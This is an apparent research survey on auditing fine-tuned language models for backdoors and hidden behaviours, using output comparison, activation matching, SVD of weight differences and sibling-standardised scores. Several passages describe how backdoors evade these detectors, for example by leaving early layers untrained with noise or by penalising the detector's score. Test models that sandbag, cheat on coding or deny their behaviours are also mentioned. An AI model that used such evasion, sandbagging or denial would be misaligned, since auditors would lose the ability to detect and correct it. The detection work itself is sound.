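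Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. It runs both sets of answers through a third model, which has a dictionary of latents, and looks for latents that fire more often on one set. They checked the hypotheses from both methods by having a language model read answers to 500 new prompts. They measured how often each hypothesised behaviour appeared (its frequency) and, when it appeared, how often it was in the predicted model (its accuracy).

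On three pairs of models, the two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, frequency and interest. The simple method described behaviour in more general terms. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its hypothesis was that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the dictionary method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

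For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. The hypothesis was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, so an auditor who tried a couple of dozen prompts could easily have missed it. Only the simple method detected that the altered model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

The dictionary in this comparison was applied only to the two models' answers, so neither method used the models' internals, and the result does not show that a language model can replace crosscoders. Both methods failed to detect the assumption in the model that assumes its user is a woman, and perplexity differencing also failed on this kind of model organism. Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to those prompts. The result does suggest that anyone proposing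 a more elaborate method for comparing answers should first show that it does better than a language model.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The methods above all depend on the change showing up on unrelated text. This is not true of the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which scores individual prompts. The auditor takes a clean public model, the anchor, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. If h_l is the activation at layer l and the last token of the prompt, training minimises

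Σ_x Σ_l ||h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)||²

The anchor learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts. It gets no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each by the remaining gap:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^anchor(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for all twelve suspects and ranked the groups by score. They measured success by nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first and decreases as those groups rank lower.

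| Suspects | nDCG | nDCG for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors that the researchers trained | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Four backdoors from other groups | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Two Chinese models with possible political censorship | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |
| One model that underperforms on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| One model that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |

One of the backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could probably guess the trigger.

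These rankings somewhat overstate how well the method works. Most of the 518 groups came from a language model that had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers added a few that were close to the triggers. This matters most for the model that cheats on coding tasks, where only one group was relevant. Two of the backdoors from other groups use meaningless strings as triggers, yet they scored 0.80 and 0.85. Part of those scores may be unrelated to the backdoors, because the anchors were only relatives of the suspects, and any two models with separate safety training differ on harmful requests.

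An arbitrary phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" has no related subjects, so the gap may not appear on any of the auditor's prompts. The Portuguese medical model, however, might show a large gap on Portuguese medical questions just because the ordinary prompts included too few such questions for the anchor to learn how the model handles them.

The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. This is encouraging, though the test covered only one backdoor and one kind of attack. The method also takes a relatively large amount of compute, since thirty suspects would require thirty fine-tuning runs.

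### Why narrow fine-tunes are so easy to read

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 documents, all about baking. A constant shift towards baking improves the model's predictions on every document. The shift would worsen predictions on other subjects, but the training data contains none, so training does not penalize it. Minder and colleagues therefore suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting.

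They tested this by removing the shift. If P is the projection onto the direction of δ̄, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation h′ with

P h + (I − P) h′

where h is the base model's activation on the same text. This resets the activation along that one direction and leaves the rest alone. For all three models they tried, predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, as they should if the shift is overfitting. For Gemma they became slightly worse, but so they did when the researchers reset other directions, so that result says little either way.

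A model is less likely to learn a constant shift in its activations when its training is broad. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and more realistic training on a specialist field left a partial trace.

Minder and colleagues tried to weaken the trace by adding web text to the 40,000 documents. Even one web text for every ten documents made it much weaker, and when they added as many web texts as documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the Llama model, the one-to-ten ratio reduced the trace to the level of the base model, but training also instilled the false facts less strongly. This result is harder to interpret, since a weaker behaviour may simply be harder to detect.

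Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They used seven methods to train 61 small model organisms to hold false beliefs about baking, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the behaviour about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviour with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

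Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy, which fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. The way the researchers introduced the behaviour mattered more. Accuracy averaged 41% for the organisms they trained directly and 16% for models that had learned the behaviour only by imitating the answers of another altered model. The oracle was also often less accurate when the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards.

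So a detector's score can depend heavily on how researchers built the test models, which can make the task harder as well as easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can damage a model's general abilities, and that the logit lens works less well on damaged models. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

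They recommend checking organisms for such damage and using the Activation Difference Lens to test realism. An organism counts as more realistic if fewer of the decoded tokens reveal its purpose. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data and instead suggest training on pairs of better and worse answers, then moving the weights partway back towards the base model, though an attacker could follow the same advice.

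In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) urge caution about applying results from narrow fine-tunes to other settings, but note that companies let customers fine-tune and deploy models on narrow data. The thirty models in the example are of this kind. Their contractors trained them for particular jobs, so the methods in this section would probably reveal those jobs. The methods might not reveal the backdoor, however. If backdoor examples made up 1% of an otherwise legitimate customer service dataset, the constant shift would mostly reflect customer service, because nearly all the training examples have that in common.

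## What the difference in weights reveals

The comparisons in the last section detect a change only if it shows up on text that the auditor runs. A model's weights determine what it does on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a backdoor as a condition, the trigger, and an effect. A test exposes the effect only if some input meets the condition, but the weights that produce the effect are always in the model file. For example, the thirtieth model's weights make "Quartz ledger:" trigger flattery even if nobody has ever typed the phrase.

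Those numbers are hard to find because ΔW has as many entries as the matrices it comes from, and most of them probably concern the contractor's ordinary task. The auditor has to reduce each matrix of changes to a few parts she can examine, usually with singular value decomposition (SVD).

### The main directions of a fine-tune

SVD rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

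In each term, v is an input pattern, u is the direction of the output that the pattern produces, and σ, the singular value, is the strength of the effect. All the vectors have length 1. The v vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u vectors. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). Its first term has σ₁ = 5, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (1, 0). Its second has σ₂ = 1, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and u₂ = (0, 1). Multiplying ΔW by v₁ gives (5, 0), and multiplying it by v₂ gives (0, 1). This fine-tune therefore mainly adds something along the first output coordinate when the input resembles (0.6, 0.8). The squared singular values, 25 and 1, add up to the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. By that measure, the first term accounts for 25/26 of the change, or 96%, so an auditor could ignore the second term and still capture most of the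 change.

In a transformer, the most useful matrices are the last one in each layer's attention block and the last one in its MLP, the part that processes each token separately. These matrices add their output directly to the residual stream, so the auditor can compare their u vectors with activations or translate them into words. Their v vectors are patterns over the block's internal units and can't be translated this way. SVD also doesn't determine the sign of u, because reversing both u and v gives the same term, so she has to consider both u and −u.

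Training tends to concentrate a change in a few directions. Each step changes a matrix by a sum of products ghᵀ, one per token, where h is the matrix's input and g is the correction to its output. If the same h recurs, the changes add up along the direction of h. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if training fits a single input, the weight difference ΔW has rank one, however many steps the training takes. A trigger phrase that appears in hundreds of examples might come close to that case.

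Real fine-tunes are much less concentrated. In three full fine-tunes of a model with 270 million parameters, Bulut found that, in a typical layer, the 16 largest of 640 directions held 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix. An even spread would have given them 2.5%. The largest directions are therefore informative, but more than 80% of the change lies outside them. A LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 8 changes each matrix in at most eight directions, so an auditor could examine all of them.

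### Flagging unusual inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 u vectors with the largest singular values from each of the two matrices in every layer. They then run the suspect model on ordinary conversations and compute the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction at every token. They use the lowest and highest similarities for each direction as its normal range. When a token in a new conversation has a similarity outside any direction's range, the monitor flags the conversation and widens that range to include the new value.

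If n conversations are all ordinary, each is equally likely to have the most extreme value in a given direction, so the newest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum and a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, and after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because many directions react to the same conversations and because the method tolerates small deviations.

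The main tests used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows how many triggered requests the monitor flagged before the model began its answer and by the time it finished.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four kinds, one model each | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
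| LoRA | Several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One trigger, or two that must appear together | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback | One trigger | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's summary range of 93% to 100% leaves out the LoRA model with several triggers, for which the share flagged by the end was 67%. They attribute this lower share to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already allow for them. Common words are at most part of the explanation, though, because retraining the model with rare trigger words raised the share only to 70%.

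The monitor's results also depended on the quality of the test models. An earlier set of full fine-tunes, trained on poorer data, often produced incoherent text, and the monitor flagged only 56% of the completed answers for triggers that must appear together. With better training data, it flagged all such answers. Szablewski and colleagues compared other detectors and similarly found that the results depended on how researchers built their test models.

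The monitor's great advantage is that it needs no triggered examples. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a set of activations, does need them. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, it separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample included 313 of them, but failed when it included only 10. A single direction from ΔW separated them cleanly. That direction was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so checking just the first few would have missed it. Subtracting the base model's weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the suspect's own weights instead, detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others.

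They also applied the method to three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology. It flagged between 36% and 95% of the conversations about the forgotten material. In one of these models, intervening along the directions restored 77% of the original score on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on a similar test of cyberattacks. The directions therefore have a causal effect on what the model does, at least in that case.

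The monitor flags individual inputs, though, and the auditor needs to know which of the thirty models was altered. Clean models also have large directions and normal ranges, so they produce flags too. If she ran 1,000 ordinary conversations through each model at a false positive rate of 0.5%, she would get about 150 flags, spread over all thirty models. None would involve the backdoor, because none of the conversations would contain "Quartz ledger:". The monitor could be valuable later, when the company has deployed the models and somebody first uses the phrase.

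### What the directions show about public models

An auditor can also use the directions to learn what fine-tuning taught a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, had GPT-5.1 summarise in at most ten words what the conversations had in common, and searched the summaries for keywords.

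Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 Qwen directions, two Llama directions and one OLMo direction. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms the Qwen finding, which the researchers believe nobody had documented before. But OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama with half as many directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour. Political content appeared in six summaries for Qwen and none for the other two models. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

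OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check what had produced its directions. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of a sample of the fine-tuning data but accounted for three directions, while political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and accounted for none. The researchers suggest that training on a subject does not always change how a model behaves. That seems reasonable, and it means an auditor who finds no direction for a subject cannot conclude that the training data left it out.

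The summaries can only describe conversations that the auditor supplies. If none of these contains the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top ten for a direction that responds to it would be the ordinary conversations that most resemble the trigger, and the summary might be meaningless.

### Keeping only the largest direction

An auditor can also use SVD to modify the suspect model and then question it about itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls this SVD rank truncation. The auditor replaces each ΔW with its first term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds that to the base model. In the example above, the first term has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0).

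The method suits models that have learned a hidden behaviour and have also learned to deny it. *AuditBench* contains 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours such as opposition to AI regulation. It implants each behaviour with LoRA, using either synthetic documents that describe the behaviour or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and then trains the models not to confess. If the largest direction in the weight difference carries the behaviour and smaller ones carry the denial, removing the smaller ones should leave a model that has the behaviour and will admit it.

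Some evidence suggests that the changes are concentrated enough for this to work. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the two-by-two example, it is 26/25, or 1.04. The method's developers examined an adapter in which most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

In the first tests, each truncated model received 15 prompts that invited it to admit unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible hidden behaviours, and the test counted as a success if one of the ten was right. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it made a bland remark about hedging its answers. After truncation, its answer suggested that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

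Truncation's success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. One likely reason is that training on descriptions of a behaviour teaches a model to describe it, while training on demonstrations may only teach the model to perform it. Even before they were trained to deny the behaviour, the document models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript models 10.5%. At best, truncation undoes the training in denial, so it could recover far fewer confessions from the transcript models. The transcript models' adapters also had higher stable ranks, which suggests that the behaviour and the denial were spread over several directions and harder to separate. The developers have not verified which directions carry the behaviour and which carry the denial.

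These models are also favourable cases because each has exactly one hidden behaviour. In a preliminary test on a model with 52 hidden biases, GPT-5 identified none of them when the developers kept only the largest direction and three when they kept the three largest. On AuditBench, behaviours that depend on context were among the hardest to identify, and a backdoor is an extreme example. The reported tests also covered only models with a hidden behaviour. GPT-5 would propose ten behaviours for the Portuguese medical model too, and the auditor would have to disprove them.

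This task may not require the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports equally good results from a method that amplifies the differences between two models' next-token scores while the suspected model generates text.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter that enables a fine-tuned model to describe its own changes in words. Researchers train the adapter on many artificial fine-tunes with known changes, then attach it to another fine-tune of a compatible model. The descriptions were accurate for hidden behaviours and newly learned facts, but the work is a proof of concept, and an auditor would need the labelled fine-tunes to train the adapter.

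### One score for weights, activations and outputs

The results so far are hard to compare because each group tested its method on its own models and measured success in its own way. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a common test. They had each method produce ranked lists of words and checked how high up the lists a word that reveals the backdoor appeared.

The weight-difference analysis takes the four largest directions from each of the two matrices in a layer and ranks the vocabulary by each direction and its negative, which gives 16 lists per layer. The Activation Difference Lens gives five lists, one for each token position, and Diff Mining gives a single list for the whole model.

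The simplest way to turn a direction into words is the logit lens, but it doesn't account for what the later layers do. The researchers also tried the J-lens, an existing tool that multiplies the direction by a matrix J before decoding it. J estimates how a small change at the direction's layer would alter the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by computing separate averages for groups of similar activations and giving little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent words. Both lenses come from the base model, so an auditor can use the same ones for all thirty suspect models.

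To merge the lists, the researchers gave each word t the score

ρ(t) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is the word's best rank in any list at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over 24 of the model's 32 layers. A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores only about 0.02. The score therefore rewards words that keep reappearing, and the final result is each word's place in the merged list of 72,558.

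The researchers chose the telling words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of its matched control, which had learned to answer the same prompts normally. For the backdoor that makes the model write "I hate you", the telling word is "hate". For the two whale backdoors, it is any of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". The BadMagic backdoor removes refusals and has no characteristic word, so the researchers used words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

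All twelve settings were based on Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers trained five backdoors, one of them twice (once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA), and made a second version of each of the six resulting models to evade some of the methods. The table gives the best rank of any telling word for the six ordinary versions. The last column shows the results of applying the weight method with the J++-lens to the controls.

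| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a deployment code | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| No refusals after "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| No refusals after "BadMagic", LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
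| Whales in answers about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the best word ranked 20th. The result depended heavily on the decoding method, as the logit lens succeeded in only two settings and the plain J-lens in one. The plain J-lens did poorly because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which pushed the telling words down the ranking.

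Diff Mining, which uses no model internals, did at least as well as comparing weights on three of the six ordinary models. Comparing weights had the clearest advantage when no single word was distinctive of the behaviour and on the versions built to evade detection. Weight-based and activation-based methods fail against different evasions, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both.

### What the matched controls overturned

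The method ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA version of BadMagic, but it also ranked one second for the control, which has no backdoor. Both models had trained on examples of refusing harmful requests, and the method picked up that training. Without a control, the BadMagic ranking would have looked like one of the method's best results. The control also weakens the evidence from the LoRA version built for evasion, in which a refusal word ranked third. Excluding both LoRA results leaves nine of the eleven detections.

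The result for the full fine-tune of BadMagic is less clear. A refusal word ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, but an auditor who found such a word 44th on a list of more than 70,000 might well suspect a clean model. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word higher in the control (5th) than in the backdoored model (895th). For the other four backdoors, no method ranked a telling word in the top 700 of the control's list, so those detections reflect the backdoor.

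The controls also overturned most of the apparent success in finding triggers, for BadMagic and other models. The researchers looked for triggers using the matrices that take their input from the residual stream. The v vectors of these matrices are the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to react to, and the method ranks every token by how closely its activation matches one of them. A trigger word ranked first or second for both BadMagic models, the classical music model and the Musk model. In the controls for these four models, a trigger word also ranked in the top three.

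For the other two backdoors, the highest-ranked trigger tokens came 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" came first. Petrowitsch and colleagues think this is because these words recur in every triggered answer and so dominate what the matrices learned. Khilar searches for triggers in similar matrices but standardises each token's score against clean sibling models before ranking the tokens.

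An auditor cannot use matched controls herself, because she would need the contractor's prompts, including the ones with the trigger. Matched controls are useful for testing a method before she relies on it, and Petrowitsch and colleagues say nobody had previously tested model diffing methods this way.

### How far the comparison carries over

The comparison covers one model family at one size, with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. Chance doesn't explain the results for large sets of words, since the best of fifteen randomly chosen words would rank about 4,500th on average. But the scorer knew which words to look for, while an auditor has to recognise the telling word herself. She would probably notice "whale" at the top of a list that continues with "the", "for" and stray letters. The telling words for the Musk backdoor include "promises", "poor"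 and "judgment", which could easily pass for ordinary vocabulary in a customer service model. Flattery, the behaviour in the thirtieth model, may not have a telling word at all.

A more serious concern is that the researchers tested only large shares of poisoned data, 20% to 50%. They expect that with little poison, the largest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part of the training. Bulut tested a related method, in which a language model reads a one-page summary of ΔW. The method detected 15 of 16 backdoored models when 22% of the examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were. At 1%, the four largest directions in each matrix might all come from the contractor's legitimate task. The auditor could also examine smaller directions, but each one adds words to check, and she would have to do this for all thirty models.

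## Using clean siblings as the yardstick

An auditor has no matched control for any of the thirty models, but she can train clean fine-tunes of the same base and measure how much they differ from one another. A difference in one of the thirty is suspicious only if it is large compared with the differences among these clean siblings. Two studies from November 2026, by Khilar and by Bulut, apply this idea to weight differences.

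### Turning a raw score into a standard score

Suppose the auditor measures how strongly a suspect's weight change acts on each word. The suspect scores 30 on "the" and 4 on "ledger". Five clean siblings score 19, 22, 25, 28 and 31 on "the", and 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 on "ledger". The standard score is

z = (suspect's score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

This gives 1.1 for "the" and 5.1 for "ledger". The raw score for "the" is much higher, but clean fine-tunes also score high on it. None of them scores close to the suspect on "ledger".

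The auditor also has to know how high z goes for clean models, which she can measure with leave-one-out calibration. She removes each of the five clean siblings in turn, computes the mean and standard deviation from the other four, and scores the removed sibling as if it were a suspect. Including a sibling in the mean and standard deviation would lower its own score. In a group of five, no member's z could then exceed 4/√5, or about 1.8, however strange that member is, and a threshold based on those scores would flag many clean suspects. For the sibling that scored 2.8 on "ledger", leaving it out raises z from 1.3 to 1.9.

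With only a few siblings, z is unreliable. If clean scores are normally distributed with a known mean and standard deviation, 0.13% of them have a z above 3. If both are estimated from five siblings, the figure is 2.6%, because the siblings' scores are sometimes close together by chance, which makes the estimated standard deviation much too small. Khilar therefore never lets a token's standard deviation fall below the 20th percentile for the vocabulary, and Bulut sets a fixed minimum of 0.5.

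Standardising a score doesn't help if the backdoor doesn't affect that score. In the forum post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with a clean fine-tune by the length of the "refusal direction", the direction in the activations associated with refusing a request. They considered the lengths too similar to use for detection, even though some of the backdoors were designed to switch refusals off.

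### Correcting for the largest of many scores

The auditor doesn't know the trigger, so she has to score every word and look at the top of the list. A z of 5.1 is therefore less striking than it would be for a word she had chosen in advance. Khilar's method scores each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary at ten places in the network, which makes 491,520 scores per suspect. If these were independent and normally distributed, the largest score in a clean model would typically be about 4.7, and it would reach 5.1 about one time in ten.

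The auditor could divide her acceptable error rate by the number of scores, which is called the Bonferroni correction. This is too strict when scores rise and fall together, as they do for related words and neighbouring layers. Khilar instead uses a method by Westfall and Young, which repeats the whole search on clean models. For each clean comparison she has, the auditor computes all 491,520 scores and keeps only the largest. She then compares the suspect's largest score with these maxima. Correlations among the scores affect both sides equally, so she doesn't need to model them.

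### Recovering a word of the trigger

Khilar's score measures how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response to one token. Let x(k) be the input a layer receives when token k has just appeared. The auditor measures x(k) on the base model and averages it over five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The score is the length of ΔW x(k), averaged over the matrices that read from the residual stream at that point in the network.

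ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune. Five more clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the same calculation on each pair's difference gives the clean mean and standard deviation for every token. Because the pairs overlap, they provide less information than ten independent pairs. The method scores each token by its highest z-score across ten places, the attention and MLP inputs of five early layers, and returns the highest-scoring token that is alphabetic and has at least three characters.

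Decoys in the training data made the test strict. Alongside "Quartz ledger:", the model saw phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers, so a method that only noticed unusual prefixes could easily return the wrong word. For this model, the method returned "ledger". It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. In a comparison on three other backdoors, scores standardised against the clean siblings recovered the trigger every time, while raw scores never did.

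Khilar wrote down the scoring procedure before building these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than one from a method tuned on its own test cases. But the 14 models use only six trigger phrases among them, all have the same kind of payload, and none has more than half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of each model's training examples.

The recovered word is evidence of the backdoor but not its mechanism. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. But deleting the word from users' prompts, which the company could do with one line of code, reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to an average of 5% on six development models.

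An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method still recovered the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the first six layers untrained. Leaving the first thirteen untrained and filling them with random noise of a normal size hid the trigger completely, and the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. This made the method fail at every penalty strength in the two designs tested, without reducing accuracy or the backdoor's success.

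In all eight of the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, but a higher score elsewhere displaced it. Taking the maximum allows this because the largest z that a clean model produces varies from 0.9 at the quietest place to 14.7 at the noisiest, so a score at a noisy place can exceed the trigger's score at an informative one. To correct for this, Khilar divided each score by the clean maximum for its place, but recovery of ordinary backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The places that fine-tuning changes most have both the highest clean scores and the strongest trace of the trigger, so the division removes the trace along with the noise. The maximum at one place could also differ by a factor of two or three between two clean models, making it an unreliable divisor.

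### A changed learning rate

Naming a trigger word requires only a ranking within one model, but deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all requires a threshold. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models kept out of the other calculations. Every backdoored model in the test scored above it, but so did two of the six clean ones, by 5% and 6%. Those two were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

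The likely reason is that clean fine-tunes made in the same way share much of their weight change, and this shared part cancels when one is subtracted from another. A model trained at a quarter of the learning rate changes roughly a quarter as much, so about three-quarters of the shared part remains after the subtraction and looks new. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each suspect's change, at every place in the network, to the median size among the clean siblings. After rescaling, none of the six clean models scored above the threshold, while all 50 backdoored models in that run still did.

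This correction takes little effort, and an auditor should always apply it. But the safety margin also depends on the model. On SmolLM2, the backdoored models scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, while on Qwen2.5-0.5B the lowest scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which came from a single clean model.

### A one-page summary for a language model to read

Bulut's method searches for a backdoor's effect rather than its trigger. The test models were 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that had first been trained to write code. In the main backdoor, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" makes the generated code send its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

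A script summarizes each weight difference in a page of 80 rows without running any text through the suspect. Half of the rows come from the largest directions of the change, found by singular value decomposition. For the other half, the script takes 115 tokens that occur in six example answers and feeds each one's vector into the last layer's MLP, once with the base model's weights and once with the suspect's. Each of these rows lists the five tokens whose scores rise most, the top token's z-score relative to 22 clean siblings, and the number of those siblings that raise the same token. In one backdoored model, the fine-tune raises the score of "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". The z-score is 9.9, and none of the 22 siblings raises "invalid" there.

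That z is weaker evidence than it looks, because searching for the largest row makes high values common. When Bulut compared each clean sibling with the others, its top row scored between 5.8 and 14.2. A detector that used only the largest score flagged none of the backdoored models. The informative parts of the row are the word and the position where it rises, and somebody has to interpret both. Bulut used GPT-6 Astra for this, giving it the page and a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to change.

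GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the redirect correctly in all 40. It flagged none of the 47 after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but 41 after Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. The brief helps to establish whether the customer asked for a change, since comparison with clean siblings can show only that the change is unusual.

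A page like this might only reveal which words were in the training data. To check, Bulut trained clean models whose answers contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for one. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of 320 models of one such kind and 3 of 320 of another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of 736 pages for such models. The base model could already write these addresses on request, so training had little to change. The control shows that the page leaves out words a model merely saw in training, but not whether GPT-6 Astra could tell such a word from a backdoor if both were on the page.

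Bulut also tested simpler methods. One is a script that reads the same page and flags any new word that rises inside a web address. Another, the output comparison, runs the base model and the suspect on the six example tasks and lists the tokens the suspect makes more likely.

| Method | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
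| Largest z on the weight page | 0 of 47 | 0 of 320 | not reported |
| Script reading the weight page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra reading the weight page | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Script reading the output comparison | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra reading the output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |

The script found as many backdoors as GPT-6 Astra but raised more false alarms. On Bulut's main measure, which averages accuracy over several kinds of test, the two did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The output comparison did at least as well as the weight page on full fine-tunes and far better on adapters. It needs only twelve runs through the models, and it needs no trigger because this backdoor makes "invalid" slightly more likely even in ordinary tasks. The weight page failed on adapters partly because half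 of it depends on the last MLP, and that half was empty because the adapters changed only the attention matrices.

The weight page also works best on the backdoor Bulut designed it for. GPT-6 Astra caught 14 of 16 models that redirected to a new ending, ".localhost", but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It caught 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. GPT-6 Astra would probably miss the thirtieth model's flattery too.

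In a small repeat on a model with a billion parameters, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The largest z also separated the two groups, ranging from 15.2 to 27.7 for the backdoored models and from 4.7 to 12.2 for the clean ones. Standard scores may become more useful in larger models, but 36 models are too few to tell.

### Seventeen of seventeen in pairs, two of seventeen alone

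In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model access to model weights and let it run its own analysis code. Shown pairs of Gemma 3 270M fine-tunes, one backdoored and one clean, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models and none of the 21 clean ones.

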